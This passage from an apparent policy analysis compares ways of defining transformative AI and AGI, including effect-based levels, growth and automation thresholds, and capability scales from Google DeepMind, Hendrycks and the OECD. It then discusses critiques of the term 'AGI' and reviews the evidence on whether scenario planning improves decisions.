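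The levels are easier to judge when applied to an example. Horowitz describes Project Maven, a US military programme that uses image recognition to analyse video from drones. If the software only lets analysts get through more footage, it doesn't reach even the lowest level, because the armed forces could cancel the contract and hire more analysts. But the same kind of software might guide swarms of cheap drones that make tanks and warships obsolete. No country could then give up the swarms unless its rivals did too, and the comparison with nuclear weapons would be fair. Anyone choosing a level first has to decide whether to classify the image recognition or the swarm it makes possible.

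AI that writes software is harder to classify, because programming is a single occupation, which suggests the lowest level, but banks, hospitals and power stations all run on software. A lasting change in how people make it could therefore affect the whole of society. Whether the change is irreversible depends partly on what employers do. The tax authority that dismissed its programmers could not return to human programming. If it had kept the sixty who understood the old code, it could have gone back, slowly and at some expense. The AI would be the same in both cases, so a level describes a technology together with the choices people make about it. A government that acts on a warning may change the classification.

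Two people could agree on every present fact about the automation of AI research and still put the same system at opposite ends of the table, because they expect different things to happen next. Human researchers still directed the work when METR examined Anthropic, so today's systems do not meet Karnofsky's condition about science. An optimist thinks AI will soon run the research alone, improve itself quickly and then speed up every other science, which would make it radically transformative. A sceptic thinks progress will stall because experiments take time and computing power is scarce, so most of the benefit will stay inside the AI industry.

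### What the levels are meant to improve

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone claim that the levels would make policy discussion clearer. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast illustrates the confusion they want to prevent. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. An official who thought the term meant something like the internet would find that figure strangely low, but she might find it alarming if she knew it meant another industrial revolution. If each level had its own name, a speaker would have to choose one, and listeners could object to the choice.

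They also want to move the discussion away from human-like AI. Definitions of AGI can lead to arguments about what intelligence is and whether a machine really has it, which can take up time meant for discussing issues such as unemployment. Terms based on effects leave those questions aside. Karnofsky similarly wrote that his definition leaves open whether AI would have consciousness or emotions.

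For strategic foresight, the claimed benefit is a wider range of futures to consider. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that people in AI policy had concentrated on the effects AI was already having and on the sudden arrival of radically transformative AI, and had neglected everything in between. In the 2022 version of their paper, they considered it plausible that transformative AI, their middle level, would arrive within a decade, possibly through larger language models. They also described four ways radically transformative AI could arrive. In a radical shift, no lesser transformation comes before it, for example because a secret research programme has one brilliant idea and uses it at once. In rapid, accelerated and incremental shifts, transformative AI comes first.

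These paths would lead the labour ministry to different plans. If AI changes work as electricity did, over several decades, most redundant clerks will have time to retrain, and the ministry will mainly have to pay for the courses. If radical change follows five years later, the new jobs may disappear before the first students have finished, and income support might be a better use of the money. A ministry that had prepared only for the sudden arrival of superhuman AI would have neither plan. The difference also matters for safety research. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that less advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe by making biological or nuclear weapons more dangerous. Agreements between governments might help prevent that, but research on controlling a superhuman system would do little.

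All of these benefits are plausible, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued for them without testing them. They could, for example, have given one group of officials the levels and another the single term, then checked which group understood its experts better.

The later game Intelligence Rising uses the scheme's top level as the goal of its technology tree. Its facilitators warn that AI can destabilise societies before reaching that level, which fits the argument for studying the middle level. Their warning isn't independent support, though, because Gruetzemacher helped design the game.

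The closest equivalent in a regular survey is Nate Silver's scale, which also uses electricity and agriculture as comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2026 survey of its panel. If we match the scale's levels to the framework's, experts gave a 35 percent chance of change at the level of transformative AI by 2040 and another 35 percent chance of something larger. The match is approximate, because Silver's scale ranks importance and doesn't measure whether anyone could undo the change. But the survey shows that experts can assign probabilities to effects when the levels come with familiar comparisons, and that their answers spread across levels that a single term would combine.

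The framework also creates a new ambiguity. It uses "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky calls "transformative AI", and "transformative AI" for something closer to Dafoe's intermediate change. A reader who finds "transformative AI" in a report has to work out which meaning the writer intends. Planners could avoid this by replacing the label with a comparison, such as "a change on the scale of electricity".

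### Problems with the levels

The definitions refer to AI with the potential to cause a change, so someone has to judge that potential before the change happens. People have been bad at this. Dafoe recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. After Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before a major funder thought it worth serious investment. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918 but saw mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and transformed naval war. Anyone who judged the carrier's potential by how its inventors used it would have greatly underestimated it.

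The framework also doesn't specify how likely a radical change must be for a system to have the "potential" to cause it. If a one in a thousand chance is enough, almost any general AI system belongs at the top level, but perhaps none does if the change has to be more likely than not. As with the earlier distinction between possible, plausible and probable futures, two people may choose different levels only because one takes "potential" to mean "possible" and the other takes it to mean "probable".

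Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that nobody can say for certain which systems belong at which level. They argue that this uncertainty is partly why planners need several levels, since a technology may turn out to be far more or less important than it first looks. That is a good reason to prepare for more than one size of change, but it doesn't help an official who has to classify a particular system this year.

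The difficulty is much smaller in scenario work. A scenario writer decides what AI does to society, so she can write one story at each level and nobody has to guess a system's potential. A forecaster can't choose the outcome, and someone will have to judge which level it reached. Effect-based terms therefore suit scenarios better than forecasts, which may explain why Zhang and Dafoe asked their respondents about machines.

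Irreversibility is even harder to establish than potential. We can observe that nobody has undone a change, but that may be because nobody has tried. Irreversibility is also the wrong test for some decisions. Suppose AI puts a million office workers out of work, and after eight years nearly all of them have found jobs as good as the old ones. Little about this is irreversible at the scale of a society, yet it is the kind of problem a labour ministry exists to deal with. A permanent change can also be trivial, like a keyboard layout that survives only because everyone has learned it. The grades for breadth and extremity exclude trivial changes, but the irreversibility test still excludes temporary disasters like these job losses.

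Advanced AI may also make other changes reversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of inequalities between countries left by colonialism, which have seemed almost impossible to remove. They suggest that radically transformative AI could erase or strengthen these inequalities, and leave the subject for future work. This possibility complicates their own definition, because if a later system can undo a change made by an earlier one, that change may not have been practically irreversible. A planner could specify the conditions, for example by counting a change as irreversible if nobody could undo it within twenty years using the technology expected in that period. This would make the definition more exact, but applying it would also require a forecast of that technology.

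The three levels are also based on the assumption that breadth and extremity increase together. A grid with two degrees of each has four cells, but the framework includes names for only three.

| | Large change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| **One part of society** | Narrowly transformative | No name |
| **All of society** | Transformative | Radically transformative |

The empty cell matters because an AI system that did nothing but design viruses would be narrow, yet it could kill hundreds of millions of people. A defender of the framework could answer that so many deaths would affect all of society, which makes the system radically transformative. But then nuclear weapons would also be radically transformative, because a nuclear war could destroy whole countries. They count as narrow only if we look at what they have done so far, which is to change how states threaten and fight one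 another. Dafoe, by contrast, named the nuclear revolution alongside the industrial revolution in both 2018 and 2022 as a measure of the most extreme effects AI could have.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone anticipated part of this objection when they warned that AI below the top level, combined with biological or nuclear weapons, could cause a catastrophe. But their levels include no term for that danger, so a minister who allocates attention by level could rank the virus designer last.

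Finally, planners may hope to get warning of change at a higher level from change at a lower one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical shift without such warning is very unlikely. Dafoe was less sure in 2018. He thought transformative innovations might emerge gradually over decades, but listed several ways they could come suddenly. For example, AI might begin to improve itself, or a new algorithm might let developers make much better use of the computers they already own.

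A lesser transformation may be useless as a warning even if it comes first. Suppose companies start selling AI systems in 2030 that could change the economy as much as electricity did, but the productivity statistics don't show a clear effect until 2040. If radically transformative AI arrives in 2036, the warning comes four years too late. The problem is worse if a company keeps its best systems for its own research, because they could then improve a great deal while having almost no effect on society. To be warned in time, a government would have to watch what the systems can do, which is the main argument for defining advanced AI by its capabilities.

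### Thresholds in growth and automation

Economists can make an effect-based definition more exact by choosing a number, such as a share of work that AI takes over (as in Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages) or a rate of economic growth.

Measuring AI by jobs or by wages can give different results. In a hypothetical economy, 60 people earn one unit of pay each and 40 people earn three units each, a total of 180. An AI system that can do only the well-paid jobs covers 40 percent of jobs but 120 of the 180 units, or 67 percent of wages. It meets Karnofsky's threshold for wages but not the one for jobs, and it qualifies because he accepts either. His reference to the tasks of 2016 also matters. Without a fixed year, AI might never cover half of all wages, because people would keep moving into work it couldn't yet do.

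A simple model connects automation with growth. Assume that making anything requires many tasks in fixed proportions, that AI does a share *s* of them at no cost, and that the people it replaces all move to the remaining tasks. Each unit of output then needs only 1 − *s* as much human work as before, so the same workforce can produce

1 / (1 − s)

times as much. The table shows the result for three values of *s*, which are also the thresholds that Gruetzemacher and his colleagues used in their 2018 survey of AI conferences.

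| Share of tasks AI does | Output grows to | Extra growth a year, if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 3.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 12 percent |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 26 percent |

On these assumptions, AI that takes over half of all work only doubles output, a modest gain compared with that of the industrial revolution. Most of the gain comes as automation nears completion, because the tasks that still need people limit total output. Karnofsky expected more from AI that could do half of the world's work, because he thought a system with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some fields and might transform science.

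The model also depends on how easily AI can replace people, which economists call substitutability. The last few tasks are less of a bottleneck if customers will accept an AI doctor, for example, than if they insist on a human one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recommend research on substitutability as a way to define breadth and extremity more objectively.

A growth threshold defines advanced AI by its effect on the economy rather than by the tasks it can do. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. At 5 percent it doubles in 14 years, and at 20 percent in less than four. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected 5 percent growth in advanced economies after rapid AI progress. That would count as "transformative" if the term means twice the usual growth rate, but not if it means ten times the usual rate, however capable the AI is. A planner who uses a growth-based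 definition therefore has to specify the multiple and how long it must last, since a country can grow quickly for a year just by recovering from a recession.

The main advantage of such a threshold is that people who disagree about intelligence can still check whether it has been met. National statistics offices publish growth figures, so the check doesn't depend on companies' own claims. But the figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI, and they leave out much of what governments worry about. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) treats growth as one of eight subjects for research, along with innovation, the distribution of income, decision-making power, geopolitics, flows of information, safety and well-being. It also proposes new economic indicators and measures of welfare.

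The UK government's Transformation Economy scenario shows how misleading economic growth could be as the only measure of AI's effect on society. In the scenario, AI puts huge numbers of people out of work, but growth barely changes because the unemployed spend less. A minister who had defined transformative AI by growth would conclude from the 2030 figures that it had not arrived.

She would do better to choose an effect more relevant to her decision. The labour ministry's staged retraining scheme expands when vacancies for junior office staff fall by a fifth. Such a drop is also an effect on society, and it would probably appear in the statistics years before anybody could say whether AI had changed society as much as electricity or the steam engine.

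## The case for measuring capabilities, and the case against one general term

The labour ministry would see a fall in vacancies before it saw figures on economic growth, but only after employers had stopped hiring. The fall could also have many causes, since firms advertise fewer jobs in a recession or when they move work abroad, and economists might need years to work out how much of it came from AI. People who define advanced AI by its capabilities want governments to test the systems instead. An evaluator can give a new system a hundred tasks that junior clerks do, compare its results with those of real clerks, and report within weeks, perhaps before the developer starts selling the system.

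Early testing matters even more for security. A system that can help design a virus is dangerous as soon as one malicious person can use it, and that danger would not appear in employment or growth figures. But early testing can raise false alarms, because a system may pass every test and then go unused if employers distrust it or the law forbids it. Test results can also overstate a system's abilities, as METR found when agents did much worse once someone judged their work as a whole.

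### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind devised a well-known scale of this kind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew up principles for a better one. Allan Dafoe, a co-author, had defined transformative AI by its effects five years earlier.

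"Levels of AGI" concludes that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do and not how it works, which avoids arguments about whether the system thinks or is conscious. The definition should cover mental tasks but not physical ones, and it should depend on potential rather than deployment. If AGI meant AI that had replaced a certain share of workers, a law that kept AI out of hospitals could delay "AGI" without changing the technology.

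The scale grades performance against people who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The writer Benjamin Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire people who specialise in a job, not people picked at random.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
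|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing tasks through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
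| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, though it may do much better on some. Morris and her colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading chatbots were already "competent" at short essays and simple programming. They rated the chatbots "emerging" overall because that was still their level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

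*Levels of AGI* (Morris, 2024) gives autonomy its own scale, alongside performance and generality. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. The same model is a tool when a clerk asks it to correct a letter and an agent when it decides benefit claims by itself. Its capability is the same in both cases, but in the second its mistakes reach claimants without anyone seeing them first. A government that measures capability and autonomy separately can restrict how people use a system without having to argue about how capable it is.

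The levels also help translate between definitions of AGI. When two scientists claimed in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, they were describing what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is closer to Virtuoso AGI. Most of the other definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed correspond roughly to Competent AGI. Somebody who says AGI is here and somebody who says it is decades away may therefore agree about what every existing system can do.

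Nobody can apply the scale exactly, though, because it has no standard set of tasks, as Morris and her colleagues acknowledge. It also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five grades, including one for agents that succeed in several domains, such as language, logic and creative work. Their grades make it easy to place a system that could do the work of a lawyer and an accountant but nothing else, which would be hard to place on the original scale.

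### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for it by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test results tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how the abilities were selected. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten from the rest.

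Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that passes everything scores 100 percent and counts as AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, correcting errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
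| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Recognising and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
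| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each of these scores is a sum of points for narrower abilities. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned both points for deduction, both points for working out what other people believe, and the single point for planning. It earned two of the four points for induction and none for adaptation, which tests whether a system can discover an unstated rule when told only whether each guess is right. Its reasoning score is therefore 7, and the ten scores add up to 57.

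The table also shows that a third of the 30 points separating GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from seeing and hearing, in which GPT-4 scored nothing. Long-term memory storage did not improve. A user who told GPT-5 her shopping list in the morning could not rely on it to remember the list in a new conversation that afternoon.

A score of 100 percent is harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not just someone with a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. They also warn that the score does not directly predict automation. Without that warning, a labour ministry might assume that a system scoring 57 percent could take over 57 percent of office work.

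Adding the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and his colleagues admit that a system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this problem its main objection to averaging. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the shares of the available points that a system earns, then

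arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀)^(1/10)

GPT-5's ten scores have an arithmetic mean of 57 percent but a geometric mean of zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. If it earned a single point for memory storage, the arithmetic mean would rise to 58 percent and the geometric mean to 49 percent. The arithmetic mean therefore barely reflects the lack of memory storage, while the geometric mean exaggerates a very small improvement in it.

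The score also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30 percent of the total, and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. If memory storage counted for nothing, the score would be 63 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the weights, the formula and the rules about memory among the choices that anyone applying the definition still has to make and should disclose. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether a system has to act on its own or only answer when asked.

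The rules about memory are the hardest to settle, because developers have found ways around models' poor memory. They can put a whole archive into the text that the model reads before answering, or let it search a database. Hendrycks and his colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability, since a long text takes a lot of computation to process and can't hold weeks of experience. But people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and nobody considers them less capable for it. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and still had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks. Its lack of memory would matter a great deal to a social worker who follows the same family for a year, but hardly at all to a clerk who needs a letter translated.

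### The OECD's nine abilities

More than 50 experts spent five years developing a third scale, which is meant for policymakers. The OECD (2025), in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, rates AI on nine things that people can do:

- using language
- dealing with other people
- solving problems
- being creative
- thinking critically, including about one's own thinking
- knowing, learning and remembering
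- seeing
- handling objects, which the OECD calls manipulation
- acting in the physical world, which it calls robotic intelligence

Each ability has its own scale from 1 to 5, with the capabilities that are hardest for AI at the top. Each level has a short description of what systems at that level can do reliably. Requiring reliability makes this a stricter test than METR's 50 percent time horizon, which allows a system to fail half the time. The result is a profile of nine numbers. Averaging them would mean little, because level 4 in vision isn't twice as good as level 2 and has no fixed relation to level 4 in creativity.

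The OECD's scale is useful for employment policy because it covers manipulation and robotic intelligence. The Google DeepMind levels do not require physical skills, and Hendrycks and his colleagues leave them out. In the UK government's Transformation Economy scenario, the new jobs for redundant office workers depend partly on manual skill and physical presence. A ministry that planned to move clerks into such jobs would want to know whether robots would soon be able to do the same work.

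The indicators are still a trial version, and peer reviewers found limitations in the scales. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, before GPT-5 existed, so officials who used the indicators at the end of 2026 were relying on two-year-old ratings.

### One system with two ratings

A hypothetical AI office assistant shows how two of these scales can give different results. The labour ministry's evaluators give it 100 mental tasks, from drafting contracts to planning rotas, and compare it with people who do each task for a living. On 60 tasks it reaches the 90th percentile. On another 20 it beats the median worker but not the best tenth. On the last 20 it is worse than the median worker but better than an unskilled one.

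Morris and colleagues rate a system by its performance on "most" tasks. If "most" means more than half, the assistant is Expert AGI, but it is only Competent if "most" means three quarters, and Emerging if it means nine tenths. The evaluators also have to decide whether the assistant can learn, because it picks up a new procedure from written instructions but forgets it by the next morning. If that doesn't count as learning, the assistant fails one of the conditions for being a general system.

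The evaluators then score it on the ten abilities. It gets full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. It gets 6 points each for working memory, retrieval, vision, and hearing, 4 for speed, and none for memory storage. The total is 68 percent, well short of AGI. One official could accurately tell the minister that the ministry has bought an expert-level AGI, and another that the system has about two thirds of the score required for AGI.

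The disagreement can also go the other way. A system that scored 100 percent would know what a highly proficient adult knows, but such an adult may be a poor accountant, translator or programmer by professional standards. If the system did worse than the median professional at most tasks, Hendrycks and his colleagues would call it AGI, but it would be only Emerging AGI on the Google DeepMind scale. The scales compare AI with different people, so neither is always stricter.

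### Ratings after GPT-5

The score of 57 percent soon became dated. The definition's website, the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two scores as the paper. Anyone can grade newer systems by hand without waiting for an official score, because Hendrycks and his colleagues designed the tasks to allow it. They expect graders' totals to differ somewhat. In October 2025 they thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100 percent within a year.

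Todd notes that even the 2025 update of the Google DeepMind paper put AI at the "emerging" level. In May 2026, a group at the same company published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should match. That brings Google DeepMind closer to the approach of Hendrycks and his colleagues. The group argues that without better measurement, researchers can't communicate progress and policymakers can't govern it well.

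Better definitions did not settle the public argument. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and consulting firm Forrester, describes an exchange about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had co-written a precise definition in *A Definition of AGI*, but according to Forrester he based his case instead on ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

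### Three dates instead of one

Planners can avoid this argument by asking about several events instead of the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues propose three stages. The capability stage begins when some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when widely used products or working practices include the capability. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

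Each stage leaves different evidence. Tests can show a capability, sales figures can show deployment, and labour statistics can show an effect on jobs.

The stages are useful because different policies should respond to different stages. Sarma and his colleagues want safety and security measures to be based on capabilities, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Labour and education policy can wait for economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. They think spending on innovation should continue whatever people believe about AGI, so they do not tie it to any stage.

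OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have safety policies that require stronger protection when a system becomes able to do particular dangerous things, whether or not anyone would call it AGI. Governments could also base such requirements on the computing power used to train a system. Officials may find this easier to observe than capability, but Sarma and his colleagues consider it crude. The same amount of computing can produce systems of very different ability, and a company can stay just below a limit.

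A labour ministry should be wary of the advice to wait for economic effects. If a nursing course takes three years and clerical vacancies collapse in one, a ministry that starts to build retraining from nothing when the statistics change will be two years late. The staged retraining scheme works better because it already has teachers and courses when the trigger occurs.

The stages may also overlap. When a company uses its best model to develop the next one, that model can have large effects even if the public has never seen it. METR found AI speeding up development in this way at Anthropic. The middle stage would not capture this because it concerns widely used products. Sarma and his colleagues add a separate trigger for this case. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

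Separating the stages matters more if the gaps between them are long. Sarma and his colleagues note that electricity took decades to raise productivity, drawing partly on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If AI spreads as slowly, the ministry will learn very little from the date of the first AGI, since most clerks will still have their jobs ten years later. But very capable systems might help firms install them, for example by rewriting old software or training staff. In that case the three dates could fall within a few years of one another, and using a single word for all of them would do less harm.

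### The argument for giving up "AGI"

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and argue that researchers should stop using AGI as the field's overall goal. They think the term creates an "illusion of consensus". Because everyone uses the same word, people assume they want the same thing and never discuss what AI is for.

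Even one company can use AGI to mean very different things. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, but according to press reports from December 2024, the company's agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system that cured malaria and was then given away might meet the charter's definition without ever meeting the agreement's. Hendrycks and his colleagues reject profit as a test because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

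Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list five other traps. Vague goals make for bad science, because nobody can refute a claim that a system is "closer to AGI". Researchers present the choice of goal as purely technical when it depends on values. They may adopt goals because of money, fashion or luck, as when they compete for the top score on a popular test that has little bearing on real use. The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what the tool should do, and the postponed decisions accumulate. The people whom AI will affect, and experts in other subjects, have little say in these choices.

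The objection about values applies even to careful definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Google DeepMind levels as an attempt to create a common language without first stating what the language is meant to achieve. Hendrycks and his colleagues give speed the same weight as reasoning, which is a decision about what matters, even though equal weights look neutral. That decision may be reasonable for comparing machines with people, but a hospital that wanted safe diagnoses would choose different weights.

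Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them. For the labour ministry, this would mean replacing "prepare for AGI" with something like "make sure that a clerk who loses her job to AI finds another within a year". Officials can tell whether they have achieved that goal, and they can pursue it whether or not Huang and Marcus call the next model AGI.

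Their case rests on argument and examples. They don't compare fields that had one vague goal with fields that had several precise ones, so we can't tell how much of the bad science comes from the term and how much from competition for money and attention. They also object to the term as a goal for research, but a planner may need a word for something she doesn't want to build, just as a defence ministry has to discuss nuclear war without aiming for it.

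### How a vague word can help

A clear advantage of a loose term is that people can start working together before they agree on what it means. Suppose the labour ministry, the defence ministry and an AI company set up a group to prepare for AGI. The labour ministry is thinking of redundancies, the defence ministry of cyberattacks and the company of its next product. If they had to settle a definition first, they might never move on to anything else. Leaving the term vague lets them soon agree that independent evaluators should test new systems before release, because all of them need the results.

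Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They cite an argument that disagreement over the meaning of privacy, another term with no settled definition, is desirable because it lets the idea adapt as technology and society change. They object to disagreement about AGI when it is hidden. The comparison with privacy is limited, however, because a judge can decide a dispute over what privacy requires, but no comparable authority can rule on whether a system is AGI.

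The vagueness becomes dangerous once somebody has to act on the word. Suppose the same group signs a promise that the company will pause development "as it approaches AGI". Everyone is satisfied, but the company later carries on because it thinks AGI is far off. The defence ministry thought the promise covered any system able to shut down a power grid, and it discovers the misunderstanding too late to renegotiate. The group could have kept "AGI" in its name and specified that capability in the promise.

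### What defenders of a general term answer

Defenders of the term "AGI" reply that its critics have shown only that people define it badly. Morris and colleagues argue that the idea matters because it connects the goals of AI developers, predictions about progress and concern about extreme risks. They want a set of levels for AGI that would let people discuss policy and progress clearly, as the standard levels of driving automation did for self-driving cars. They also invite researchers to examine their disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, which is much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for.

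Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They doubt it would be enough, because people often embrace AGI precisely to give the field a single goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also think the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise expectations that no definition can remove, and that interested parties will use those expectations to ask for money and power. The exchange between Huang and Marcus supports them on this point. But their objections are much stronger against AGI as a goal than as something to measure.

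A defender of the general term can also use the critics' specific terms alongside it. Hendrycks and his colleagues name six other kinds of AI that matter for strategy, and say that some could arrive before AGI. For example, "Pandemic AI" could create new infectious diseases, and "Replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Sarma and his colleagues list eight families of definitions and warn against treating AGI as a single threshold, but they still use the term throughout their analysis.

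Generality also has consequences that are easy to miss when capabilities are tested separately. A bookkeeper replaced by AI that can only keep accounts can learn to manage an office or sell insurance, but retraining her for another desk job achieves nothing if AI can learn that job as quickly as she can. A ministry that tested AI separately on bookkeeping, office management and insurance sales might see modest results in all three and plan to retrain workers, without realizing that the same system can master an untested job quickly enough to ruin the plan.

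## Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

Once a labour ministry knows which capabilities and effects it wants to plan for, it still has to decide whether a scenario workshop is worth its analysts' time. Most of the evidence on this comes from companies, transport agencies and business schools, which used scenarios long before anyone planned for advanced AI.

### Success stories and reviews

Advocates of scenario planning usually point to companies that benefited from it. Shell is the most famous example, and the parcel company UPS is another. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a scenario called "Brave New World" described a deregulated, global market very different from the one UPS worked in at the time, and convinced managers to invest in retail locations. But UPS might have made the same investment anyway, and companies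 have little reason to publicise scenarios that led them to waste money.

Comparisons between firms have a similar weakness. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) cite research that found firms using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but they point out that strong firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest companies in the United States, reported using scenarios, so the method was common long before anyone ran an experiment on it.

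Reviewers have mostly been disappointed by the evidence on scenario planning. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely offer robust evidence. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) found almost no studies with large samples, so the results can't be combined in a meta-analysis. *Emerging lessons on how participatory scenario planning can support sustainable land management* (Pusingha, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers on scenarios that local people help to write, and described the effectiveness of such work as underexplored.

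The evidence is even weaker because there are so many methods. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) count 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which have been tested. A good result for one method is little evidence that the others work.

### Experiments with students

Scenario planners hope to reduce overconfidence. Suppose a manager estimates ranges for next year's sales, costs and other figures, and is 90 percent sure that each range will contain the true figure. If only half of them do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident.

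Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios change the ranges people give in their forecasts. MBA students forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as a company's market share, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But the study had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges simply because they were answering the same questions again. Wider ranges are also an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow.

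Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had first read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. If both results are right, scenarios can either lower or raise people's confidence, and a planner would need to know which to expect.

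Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied a different bias called framing bias, in which the wording of a choice changes people's decisions even though the facts are the same. For example, the head of the tax authority might approve a plan that "keeps 300 of our 400 programmers" but reject the same plan if it "dismisses 100". The researchers randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

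Random assignment makes this the best-designed of the three student experiments. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just worked through an elaborate process may rate the result highly even if it is poor. Derbyshire and colleagues also doubt that the findings apply to executives, because the participants were students and the exercise lacked the many connected problems of a real strategy. They make similar objections to Schoemaker's experiments, in which some questions were about subjects such as how many medals would be won at an upcoming Olympics.

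### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. A detailed story makes an event seem more likely than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found in their study of forecasters. A manager who is too sure of one future may therefore take others seriously after reading vivid stories about them.

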